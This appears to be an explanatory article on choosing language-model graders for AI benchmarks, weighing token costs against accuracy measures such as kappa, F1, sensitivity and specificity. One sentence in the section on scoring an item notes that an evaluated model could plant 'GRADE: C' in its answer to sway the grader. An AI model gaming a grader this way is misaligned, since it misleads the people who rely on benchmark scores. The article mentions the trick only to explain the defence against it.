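# Choosing a language model to grade AI benchmarks: cost against accuracy

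## What an LLM grader does and how its accuracy is measured

An LLM grader is a large language model that reads another model's output and gives a verdict on it, such as "correct", "harmful" or "four points out of seven". Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or "autograder", and they call the model being graded the "evaluated model". Benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing AI models, rely on graders wherever the output is free text. Whoever runs the benchmark pays for the text that the grader reads and writes, and prices differ greatly between graders. A cheap grader is good enough only if its verdicts are right often enough, and researchers measure this in several ways that can give conflicting results.

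### Why free text needs a grader

A short program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but short written answers are harder to grade because the same answer can be written in different ways. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and a model replies "all real numbers except -4". Comparing characters would mark this reply wrong, even though it is equivalent to the reference. Proofs are harder still, because a correct final answer can rest on a faulty argument and many Olympiad problems have no final answer, so the grader has to follow the reasoning.

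Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, prefer open questions to multiple choice because they are closer to how people use chatbots and because a model can't succeed by eliminating wrong options. The answers they collected at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) typically ran to 100–400 words, and having experts grade them all would have cost too much and taken too long. An agent transcript, the step-by-step record of what a model did with its tools, can be much longer. In AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks on which Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) stress-tested graders in *Judge Reliability Harness*, the grader must decide whether a model went along with a harmful request over a task of many steps.

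The name "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of the practice. They compared the preferences of GPT-4, a model long since superseded, with those of 58 human labelers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 and the labelers agreed more than 80% of the time, and many others began using LLMs as judges because of this result.

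### One item, from question to score

AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and AISI's *Model Grading* documents how it grades each item. For example, a dataset row might contain the question "What is the capital of France?" and the criterion that the answer should name Paris. After the evaluated model answers the question, Inspect fills in a template with the question, the answer, the criterion and grading instructions, and sends it to the grader. Under the default instructions, the grader gives its reasoning and then ends with the line "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Inspect extracts the grade with a search pattern. Correct counts as 1, incorrect as 0 and partial credit, where the benchmark allows it, as 0.5. The benchmark's published accuracy is the average score over all items.

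Small decisions in this chain affect the result. The pattern takes the last grade in the grader's reply, since an evaluated model could write "GRADE: C" into its answer and the grader might repeat it while reasoning. If the reply contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves the item out of the average rather than counting the answer as wrong. If the user names no grader, the evaluated model grades itself. On the usual default settings, a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next.

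### Kinds of verdict, and what the grader gets to see

A binary verdict has two options, such as correct or incorrect, or whether a response violates a policy in the safety benchmark HarmBench. An ordinal score places the output on a scale, such as 0 to 7 for Olympiad proofs or 1 to 6 for the student essays in the PERSUADE dataset. Some schemes mix the two. The example prompt that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen publish has grades for correct, partially correct and incorrect, plus a fourth for a refusal to answer, which is not a point on the scale.

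In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that this gets expensive because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They add that scoring each answer on its own scales better but can miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences when the grader changes. Pairwise graders tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

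A grader can give any of these verdicts with or without a correct solution to compare against (reference-based grading) or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria to apply. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) tests a "blind" setting, where the grader sees only the problem and the candidate proof, and a "full" setting, where it also sees a reference solution and marking scheme. A rubric can also split the grading of a long answer into many small verdicts. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026), a benchmark on adapting laboratory protocols, the grader scores each criterion separately as 0, 1 or 2, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and divides the sum by the points available. For behavior such as flattery or refusal, there is often no correct answer to show, and the prompt gives the same criterion for every item.

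### Measuring a binary grader

Measuring a grader takes trusted labels, meaning verdicts that one accepts as correct, usually from human experts. A sample of outputs with both trusted labels and grader verdicts is a calibration set. Suppose one has 200 answers, of which experts passed 60 and failed 140, and a grader produced the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
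|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted label: pass | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Trusted label: fail | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the two match: (48 + 126)/200, or 0.87.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by two conditional probabilities. Z is the trusted label and Ẑ is the grader's verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Sensitivity is Pr(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1), the share of truly correct answers that the grader passes, here 48/60 = 0.80. Specificity is Pr(Ẑ = 0 | Z = 0), the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails, here 126/140 = 0.90. Precision is the share of the answers it passes that are truly correct, here 48/62 = 0.77. On a safety test the positive class is normally the harmful answer, so sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader identifies.

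Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. The experts pass 30% of the answers and the grader 31%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.30 × 0.31 = 9.3% of the items and both would fail 0.70 × 0.69 = 48.3%, which makes a chance agreement of 0.576. Kappa is the observed gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.69

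A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). It is 2 × 48/(60 + 62) = 0.79 with "pass" as the positive class and 2 × 126/(140 + 138) = 0.91 with "fail" as the positive class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.85, so the 60 passes count as much as the 140 fails.

Luong and colleagues checked a grader of short mathematical answers against human labels on 800 solutions. It passed 517 of the 525 correct solutions and failed 274 of the 275 incorrect ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.98. This is among the easier grading tasks because the grader is given the right answer and mostly has to recognize it in another form.

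### When one class is much larger

Now replace the invented grader with one that fails every answer without reading it.

| Measure | Grader above | Fails everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.77 | undefined |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0 |

Raw agreement with human graders can make a useless grader look almost as good as a useful one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports an example from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 Olympiad proofs with human marks. In a sample of 200, about 30% of the proofs pass, so a grader that fails every proof agrees with the humans 71.5% of the time. On the whole set, it agrees 65.9% of the time. One real grader reached 79.5% on the same sample, only eight points higher, but its kappa, which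 corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, compared with 0 for failing every proof.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree often. It is exactly zero whenever one rater gives every item the same verdict and the other does not. Imbalanced classes can also lower it when both raters are competent. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two human raters agreed on 70% of one model's open-ended mathematics answers with a kappa of 0.00, which the paper attributes to class imbalance.

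In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to kappa. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, so it does not fully penalize a grader for being stricter or more lenient than the humans, which is one of the things to be measured. They prefer Scott's pi, which has the same formula but assumes a single pass rate pooled from both raters. For the invented grader, the two coefficients are almost identical because the pass rates, 30% and 31%, are so close. For the grader that fails everything, pi is −0.18 and kappa is 0. No single measure is safe to rely on alone, so the four counts in the table are worth publishing, since every binary measure can be calculated from them.

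### Scores on a scale

Exact agreement is a strict measure for ordinal scores because, when the trusted score is 6, it counts a 5 as just as wrong as a 1. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the trusted one. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, ignores these distances. It ranks each set of scores and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. If experts give four proofs 1, 3, 4 and 6 points and a grader gives them 3, 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 1.75 points.

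The same grader can look much better on one measure than on another. In tests by Dev and colleagues, one grader gave the expected score to only 40% of paraphrased essays on a 1-to-6 scale. They also report that, on the essay benchmark, this grader's scores were off by 0.34 points on average and had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the trusted scores. These figures are rough because each test used only ten essays. Another measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

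### Human labels as a ceiling

All of this treats the trusted label as the truth, which is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. For trivia questions with reference answers, Thakur and colleagues found that individual humans matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Agreement is lower on proofs. Two experts who graded the 48 solutions collected by Ospanov and colleagues gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. On research-level proofs, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports exact agreement in 56.2% of 144 comparisons, even though its scale has only four steps.

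A grader that matches one such expert 60% of the time may therefore be about as good as a second expert. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling (2026)*, a study of scoring language learners' speech, makes it possible to calculate how closely a grader can match human labels. Even a perfect grader's correlation with a set of labels cannot exceed the square root of the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences rather than rater noise. The average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, so the limit is 0.99. A single rater's reliability was 0.371, which gives a limit of about 0.61. The same grader can therefore score much higher against the average of many raters than against a single rater.

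The ceiling limits what one can measure, and a grader may well agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human preferences in 85% of first-turn comparisons, while humans matched each other in 81%. When labelers saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their minds in 34%.

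Ties and rounding lower measured accuracy further. The 81% counts only comparisons in which both sides chose a winner. With ties included, human agreement drops to 63%, partly because there are three possible verdicts instead of two. Grayzel's graders could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the humans could use the whole range. Proofs that the humans scored differently therefore end up tied, which limits the rank correlation. Luong and colleagues calculate that even the best possible grader restricted to these four grades would have a mean absolute error of 3.9% on IMO-GradingBench.

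### Good rankings from wrong scores

A grader that makes similar errors on every model's answers can still rank the models correctly. Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and compared each grader's ranking of them with the human ranking. A program that only looked for the reference answer inside the response had a Scott's pi of 0.64, far below the humans' 0.96, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human one. However, some graders with more than 90% agreement gave a model a score over 10 points away from the human score.

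Averaging a grader's scores also improves accuracy. When Luong and colleagues asked models to sort individual proofs into four grades, the best model was right 54% of the time. A second grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.96. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging, because the second grader also had reference solutions and guidelines.

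The models keep their order only if the grader is about equally strict with all of them, which is not guaranteed. Sivakumar and colleagues regraded 20 of their tasks with a second grader, which gave the same mark as the first on 81.2% of the criteria and almost never differed by more than one step. All nine evaluated models scored higher, by between 0.025 and 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest increase went to the model that did the regrading. The top five kept their order, but two pairs lower down changed places.

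Correlation and agreement therefore need separate checks. *Judge's Verdict (2025)* tested 54 graders and found 36 whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better. Only 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by Cohen's kappa. Neither check measures the size of the differences between scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a grader and a human both preferred the refined version of a program in nearly every pair, and their rankings correlated at 0.77, but the gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large in the grader's scores as in the human's. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to tell which of them was wrong, and the error could not be detected from the rank correlation.

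## What grading costs

Vendors sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. At the end of 2026, output usually costs five times as much. Estimating a grading bill requires counting the tokens the grader reads and writes, and often counting the same text many times.

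### The cost formula

The cost of grading a benchmark is

cost = N × r × k × m × (F × p_in + H × p_cache + O × p_out)

The part before the brackets is the number of requests. N is the number of items, and r is the number of runs, or attempts by the evaluated model at each item. k is the number of criteria that the grader judges in separate requests, and m is the number of times it makes each judgment. The part in brackets is the price of one request. F is the number of fresh input tokens, H is the number of cached input tokens, and O is the number of output tokens. Cached tokens are ones the vendor has stored from an earlier request and sells at a discount. Each p is the price per token of the corresponding type.

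The four counts multiply, so modest choices can require a large number of requests. A benchmark with 1,000 items, three runs, 20 criteria and three repeats needs 180,000.

O includes reasoning that the user may never see. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning". If a grader reasons for 2,000 tokens before giving a one-line grade, the user pays for all 2,000, so the length of the visible reply is a poor guide to the cost.

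The largest term depends on the task. The token counts below are invented but realistic, and the last column assumes that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, one verdict | 600 | 400 | 77% |
| Answer with 20 criteria, one request each | 60,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| Agent transcript, one verdict | 80,000 | 1,000 | 6% |

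When answers are short, most of the cost comes from the text the grader writes, so the reasoning setting affects cost more than the length of the prompt does. When the grader has to read a long transcript, most of the cost comes from that reading, and a little more reasoning adds little to the total. Grading with the rubric is expensive because the grader reads the same answer 20 times. Caching reduces this cost a lot, as does putting all the criteria into one request.

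Grading each criterion in a separate request can add little to the cost when the texts are short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-priced graders judge 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, both one at a time and a whole rubric at a time. They report that separate requests multiplied the cost by far less than the number of criteria, probably because the grader writes a verdict for every criterion either way, and writing is the expensive part.

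### A long grading task in full

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for a long grading task. In this benchmark, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The grader checks each submission against a rubric that the researchers wrote with one of the original paper's authors. The rubrics have 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

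For each criterion, the grader gets the paper, neighboring parts of the rubric and the files from the submission. If the files don't all fit, it ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ones. It reads about 50 million tokens and writes about 2 million for a whole submission. The average rubric has 416 criteria, so the grader reads about 120,000 tokens and writes about 4,800 per verdict. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, reading accounts for 83% of the bill.

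To choose a grader, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and checked the grades from five OpenAI models against their own. The last column below shows the cost of grading 20 papers with three runs each, the setup they used to evaluate most of their agents.

| Grader | F1 | Cost per submission | Cost of 60 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $480 |
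| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $3,960 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $4,320 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $7,200 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $49,800 |

Newer models have superseded all five, so this table is no longer a good basis for choosing a grader, but it does show that a more expensive model can be less accurate. o1-mini and GPT-4o both cost more than o3-mini and were less accurate, so there was no reason to use either. o1 was the most accurate, but its F1 was only 0.01 higher than o3-mini's, and it cost $764 more per submission, or $45,840 more for all 60.

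Even that 0.01 difference may not be real. Starace and colleagues say that o1's slight leads over o3-mini on criteria about writing code (0.74 against 0.72) and running it (0.84 against 0.82) could be noise. On criteria about matching the paper's results, o3-mini was ahead (0.94 against 0.88). Starace and colleagues used o3-mini for their main experiments.

They also tried to save money by giving the grader fewer criteria. A lighter version of the benchmark drops the criteria about running the code and matching the results, which lowers the cost of grading from $66 to about $10, but o1's scores on it correlate only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full benchmark. They also tried keeping the whole rubric but merging everything below its third level, so that the grader scores a group of criteria at once. On the one submission they report, this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the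 score. They call the finding preliminary and say merging worked badly in some other cases.

### Average and marginal cost

One way to compare graders is to divide cost by accuracy, and Dev and colleagues report a cost per accuracy point for graders on safety benchmarks. This average is easy to misread. The marginal cost, which is the extra money divided by the extra accuracy, is usually more useful. For the PaperBench graders that are worth considering, the two look like this:

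| Grader | Average cost per 0.01 of F1 | Marginal cost per 0.01 over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.80 |
| o3-mini | $0.80 | $2.42 |
| o1 | $9.88 | $764 |

By average cost, GPT-4o-mini is almost six times as good value as o3-mini, but its F1 score is only 0.10 higher than the 0.49 that guessing gets. Guessing is the best value by this measure because it gets that score for free.

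The average cost per correct grade favors cheap, inaccurate graders because prices vary much more than accuracy. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing is right half the time and a perfect grader is always right, so dividing cost by accuracy at most doubles it. A grader that does no worse than chance therefore has a lower average cost than any grader that costs more than twice as much. Prices often differ by a factor of 10 or 100, and ranking graders by average cost is then the same as ranking them by price.

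Counting only the accuracy above chance helps, but it still favors the poor grader, because GPT-4o-mini costs $0.80 per 0.01 and o3-mini costs $1.94. The marginal costs suggest choosing o3-mini instead. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to o3-mini adds 0.24 of F1 for $58 per submission, which most people who run such an expensive benchmark would pay. The next step up costs more than 300 times as much per 0.01, and few would pay for it.

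### Token prices at the end of 2026

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of grading 1,000 short answers and 1,000 transcripts like those in the earlier example. Anthropic's prices come from its *Claude Fable 5.2*, its *Claude Haiku 5.5* and its general price list. OpenAI's prices are from late September, before it released GPT-6.2, and Google's apply from December 1.

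| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 short answers | 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (flagship) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $26 | $850 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (flagship) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $21 | $680 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (upper middle) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $10 | $340 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (upper middle) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $10 | $340 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $5.20 | $170 |
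| GPT-6 Sol (middle) | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $5.20 | $170 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.26 | $8.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.26 | $8.50 |
| Perplexity's Decider (open-weight) | $0.02 | – | free | $0.01 | $1.60 |

The Decider has no output charge because it returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Rao and Callison-Burch, who call it a decision model, tested it on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, but not on long agent transcripts.

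Even a flagship model is affordable for grading short answers, at about two cents per verdict. Price tier starts to matter with transcripts, long rubrics and repeated runs. PaperBench's 50 million input and 2 million output tokens would cost $480 with Fable 5.2, $120 with Sonnet 5.5 and $6 with Haiku 5.5, before any discount. These figures assume that each model would use as many tokens as the old graders, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

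Long prompts can also trigger a higher rate. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so the PaperBench job could cost up to $30 and the cost gap between Haiku and Fable shrinks from 80-fold to 16-fold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prompts above 272,000 tokens double the input price and raise the output price by half for the whole request. Anthropic's larger models have no such surcharge.

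Batch processing halves the price of both input and output at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google has a similar half-price tier. The vendor returns results later instead of immediately, but this often doesn't matter because grading is rarely urgent.

Caching saves money only on text that the grader reads more than once. On Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs a tenth of the normal price. In the example with 20 criteria, grading one answer costs $0.16 without caching. If 2,900 of the 3,000 tokens in each prompt are the same every time, and the first request stores them for the other 19 to reuse, the cost falls to about $0.06. Output then makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost, up from a quarter. Caching saves almost nothing when the grader gives a single verdict on each transcript, because only the instructions repeat.

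The discounts can be combined. With batch processing as well, grading the same answer costs about $0.03, less than a fifth of the original price. The reduction is larger for input alone. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from August, lists Sonnet 5 at $2 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones in a batch.

### How fast prices fall

All these figures will soon be out of date, although estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that token prices for a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites research on two sets of mathematics problems, where the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024.

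None of these estimates measures grading, but if the price of grading fell 10-fold a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, a price comparison would be off by a factor of 3.2 after six months. Grading a submission with o1 would drop from $830 to $83 within a year, not far above the $66 that o3-mini cost when Starace and colleagues chose it over o1. A finding that a grader is too expensive therefore goes out of date quickly, unlike a finding about the accuracy of a particular model version, which stays true even if people stop using that version.

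Relative prices change as well, because vendors don't cut every tier equally. On Anthropic's August rate card, the flagship Fable 5.1 cost 10 times as much as Haiku 4.5. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5, because the flagship's price fell by 20% and the small model's by 90% when these successors replaced them. Someone who chose between the two tiers in August would have good reason to reconsider in December.

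List prices can also rise. Gemini 4 Carbon cost twice as much on December 1 as on November 30 because a promotion ended, and Google plans the same for Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. A study is much more useful later if it reports token counts and the date of its prices along with dollar costs, because readers can then recalculate the costs at current prices.

### Costs missing from the price list

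**Failed requests.** If a share f of requests fails and each is repeated until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − f), so a 5% failure rate adds about 5% to the bill. Google charges only for requests that succeed, except for very long Gemini 4 outputs that time out. But the vendor counts a reply without a readable grade as a success, so the user pays for it in full. Starace and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o, just to extract the score from the grader's reply. Rao and Callison-Burch leave out judgments without a usable verdict when they calculate accuracy, which is reasonable, but a grader's failure rate then needs to be reported next to its accuracy.

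Retries can add more to the cost in systems with several steps. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) built a benchmark for graders of answers about very long videos, using models to write and check the questions. They allowed each starting point up to six attempts per phase. They spent $352 including rejected attempts, or about $1 per accepted question. They kept the cost down by running free and cheap checks first, so only questions that passed reached the two video models that accounted for more than 90% of the spending.

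Many safety benchmarks contain the material that vendors' safeguards look for, so a model may refuse to grade some answers. Fable 5.2 automatically redirects many flagged questions on biology and cybersecurity to older, weaker Opus models, but users of Anthropic's API have to configure this fallback themselves. Someone who pays for a flagship model to grade answers about pathogens may get some verdicts from a different model, or no verdict for some answers. The most dangerous answers seem the most likely to trigger a safeguard, so the missing verdicts would not be a random sample.

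A cheaper model isn't always faster. In the main test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the 5,003 verdicts cost about $1.80 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $4.20 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Luna took 14 minutes and Gemini took 16, while DeepSeek took an hour and 45 minutes. An hour or two makes little difference to a finished benchmark, but it matters when developers are waiting for results after every change. OpenAI charges more for faster results. A million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra cost $5 in a batch, $10 at the standard rate and $20 in fast mode.

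**Hosting.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying per token, but the hardware costs money even when idle. If a rented machine costs $2 an hour and processes 5 million tokens an hour (both numbers are invented), grading costs $0.40 per million tokens when the machine is always busy and $4 when it is busy a tenth of the time. To match the Decider's hosted price of $0.02, the machine would have to process 100 million tokens an hour.

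Cost is therefore often a weak reason to host a small grader. Confidentiality can be a stronger one, since by default Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days. The loss in quality may also be tolerable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

Calibration sets and rubrics take expert time to make. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one submission takes an expert 12 hours, which would cost $1,200 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. At that rate, grading one submission for each of their five test papers would cost $6,000, more than using o3-mini to grade all 60 submissions. Each rubric took even longer to make, at "many tens of hours". If each took 40 hours at the same rate, 20 rubrics would cost $80,000. These are one-time costs, so they matter less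 for a benchmark that many people use for years than for one that its makers run only a few times.

### Grading compared with the rest of the evaluation

Experts cost more than any of the PaperBench model graders. At $1,200 per submission, they cost 18 times as much as o3-mini and nearly 50% more than o1, and grading all 60 submissions by hand would cost $72,000. The gap in dollars is smaller on simpler tasks. Islam and Song paid about $4.70 per pair for people to check 152 pairs of answers, and about $0.50 per pair for their automated pipeline.

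Grading costs can also be compared with the cost of running the evaluated model. An o1 agent's 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper cost about $400 in model fees, and grading it with o3-mini added about a sixth to that. Grading it with o1 would have cost twice as much as the attempt.

For short answers, the cost of grading relative to answering depends mostly on the tiers of the answering and grading models. If Fable 5.2 reads a 200-token question and writes 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, its answer costs about eight cents. Grading that answer at the rates above adds about 25% to the cost with Fable and about 0.3% with Haiku 5.5.

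A cheaper grader saves little when the evaluated model accounts for most of the spending. Replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini would have cut the combined cost of running and grading a PaperBench attempt by 12%, from $466 to $408, but lowered the grader's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.59.

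## How grading errors change a benchmark score

Whether a cheaper grader is worth the savings depends on how much its extra mistakes change the published score. Wrongly passed answers and wrongly failed ones cancel out in the total, so the score can be nearly right even when the grader misjudges many answers. The same grader can produce a score that is far off for another model, because the score depends on the share of the model's answers that are actually correct, as well as on the share of correct answers the grader passes (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers it fails (its specificity).

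### The expected score

Let θ be the true share of positive items, such as correct answers or harmful ones, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The grader marks as positive a share q1 of the truly positive items and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of the negative ones. On average it therefore reports

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

This is a straight line when plotted against θ. It starts at 1 − q0 because false positives produce a score above zero even if no item is positive. Its slope is q0 + q1 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

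The bias is the reported score minus the true one:

p − θ = (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) − (1 − q1) × θ

False positives raise the score and false negatives lower it. The two effects cancel when a model's true accuracy θ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), where q0 is the grader's specificity and q1 is its sensitivity. Models below this accuracy score too high, and models above it score too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 overestimates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is under 75%.

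The invented grader in the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, gives the true score only when about 33% of the answers are correct. Experts passed 30% of those answers and the grader passed 31%, so it looks almost unbiased. If a better model answered 80% of the questions correctly, the same grader would report 66%.

### Rare harms and common successes

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, so that the reported rate is p = 0.9θ + 0.05, where θ is the true rate. On a safety test, a model gives harmful responses to 2% of the prompts. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader correctly flags 190 of the 200 harmful ones, but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The reported harm rate is 6.8%, and 72% of the flagged responses are harmless. If the developers then halve the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%, a drop of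 13% instead of 50%. False positives can inflate attack success rates in the same way.

On a capability test, the same grader does almost no damage. A model with a true score of 60% gets 59%.

The table adds a grader that rarely raises false alarms but misses more, and its mirror image.

| True rate | q0 = 0.95, q1 = 0.95 | q0 = 0.99, q1 = 0.90 | q0 = 0.90, q1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 10.9% |
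| 2% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% |

On a calibration set with equal numbers of positive and negative items, all three graders would be right about 95% of the time, so overall agreement would not help in choosing between them. The second grader is clearly the best for the safety test, because with it, halving the actual rate of harm lowers the reported rate by about a third, but it is one of the two worst for the capability test.

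If θ is the true rate, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the score by 1 − θ points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by θ points. Specificity therefore matters 49 times as much as sensitivity at a true rate of 2%, but sensitivity matters 1.5 times as much as specificity at 60%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same line to convert a safety limit on the true failure rate into the corresponding limit on the rate at which the grader flags failures. With the first grader, a limit of 2% harmful responses becomes a limit of 6.8% flagged responses. Applying the 2% limit directly to the grader's verdicts would reject even a model that never gave a harmful response, because the grader would still flag 5% of its responses.

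### More test items or a better grader

If the grader has the same error rates for every evaluated model, the constant 1 − q0 cancels when two models are compared, and the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J. A true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.5 points when J is 0.9 and to 3.5 when J is 0.7, which makes it harder to tell from chance.

More test items can make up for the smaller gap. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap J times as large takes about 1/J² times as many items. That is about 1.2 times as many when J is 0.9, twice as many when J is 0.7, and four times as many when J is 0.5.

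This rule works for scores in the middle of the range, where false verdicts barely change the random variation. For rare harms, it underestimates the number of responses needed, because false positives also add noise. Suppose developers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, with a separate sample of prompts for each model. With perfect grading, they need about 2,300 responses per model. With the grader that has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, they need about 11,500, which is 5 times as many rather than the 1.2 times given by the rule. With the grader that has a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.90, they need about 4,500, even though its J is slightly lower.

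The extra items can cost more or less than a better grader, depending on the cost of producing the answers. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.2 grades short answers with a J of 0.9 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with a J of 0.7 (both values are invented). Haiku then needs 1.65 times as many items for the same precision. At the prices in the previous section, an answer written by Fable costs about 8 cents, and grading it adds 2 cents with Fable and almost nothing with Haiku. Grading with Haiku costs about a third more in total, because it requires 65% more answers from Fable. If Haiku is the model being evaluated, an answer costs a tenth of a cent, and the total cost with Haiku as the grader is about a tenth of the total with Fable.

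A fixed benchmark may have no more items to add. Rerunning the same questions reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from having few questions. Adding items also doesn't correct the shift that grading errors cause in a single model's score. The model with 2% harmful responses would still score 6.8% on a million prompts.

### When the grader treats models differently

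Adding items can make matters worse if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true score of 60% and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The measured scores will be about 59% and 61%. With 1,000 items, most people would dismiss a gap of two points as noise. With 100,000, the gap is about nine standard errors, and the second model wrongly appears almost certain to be better.

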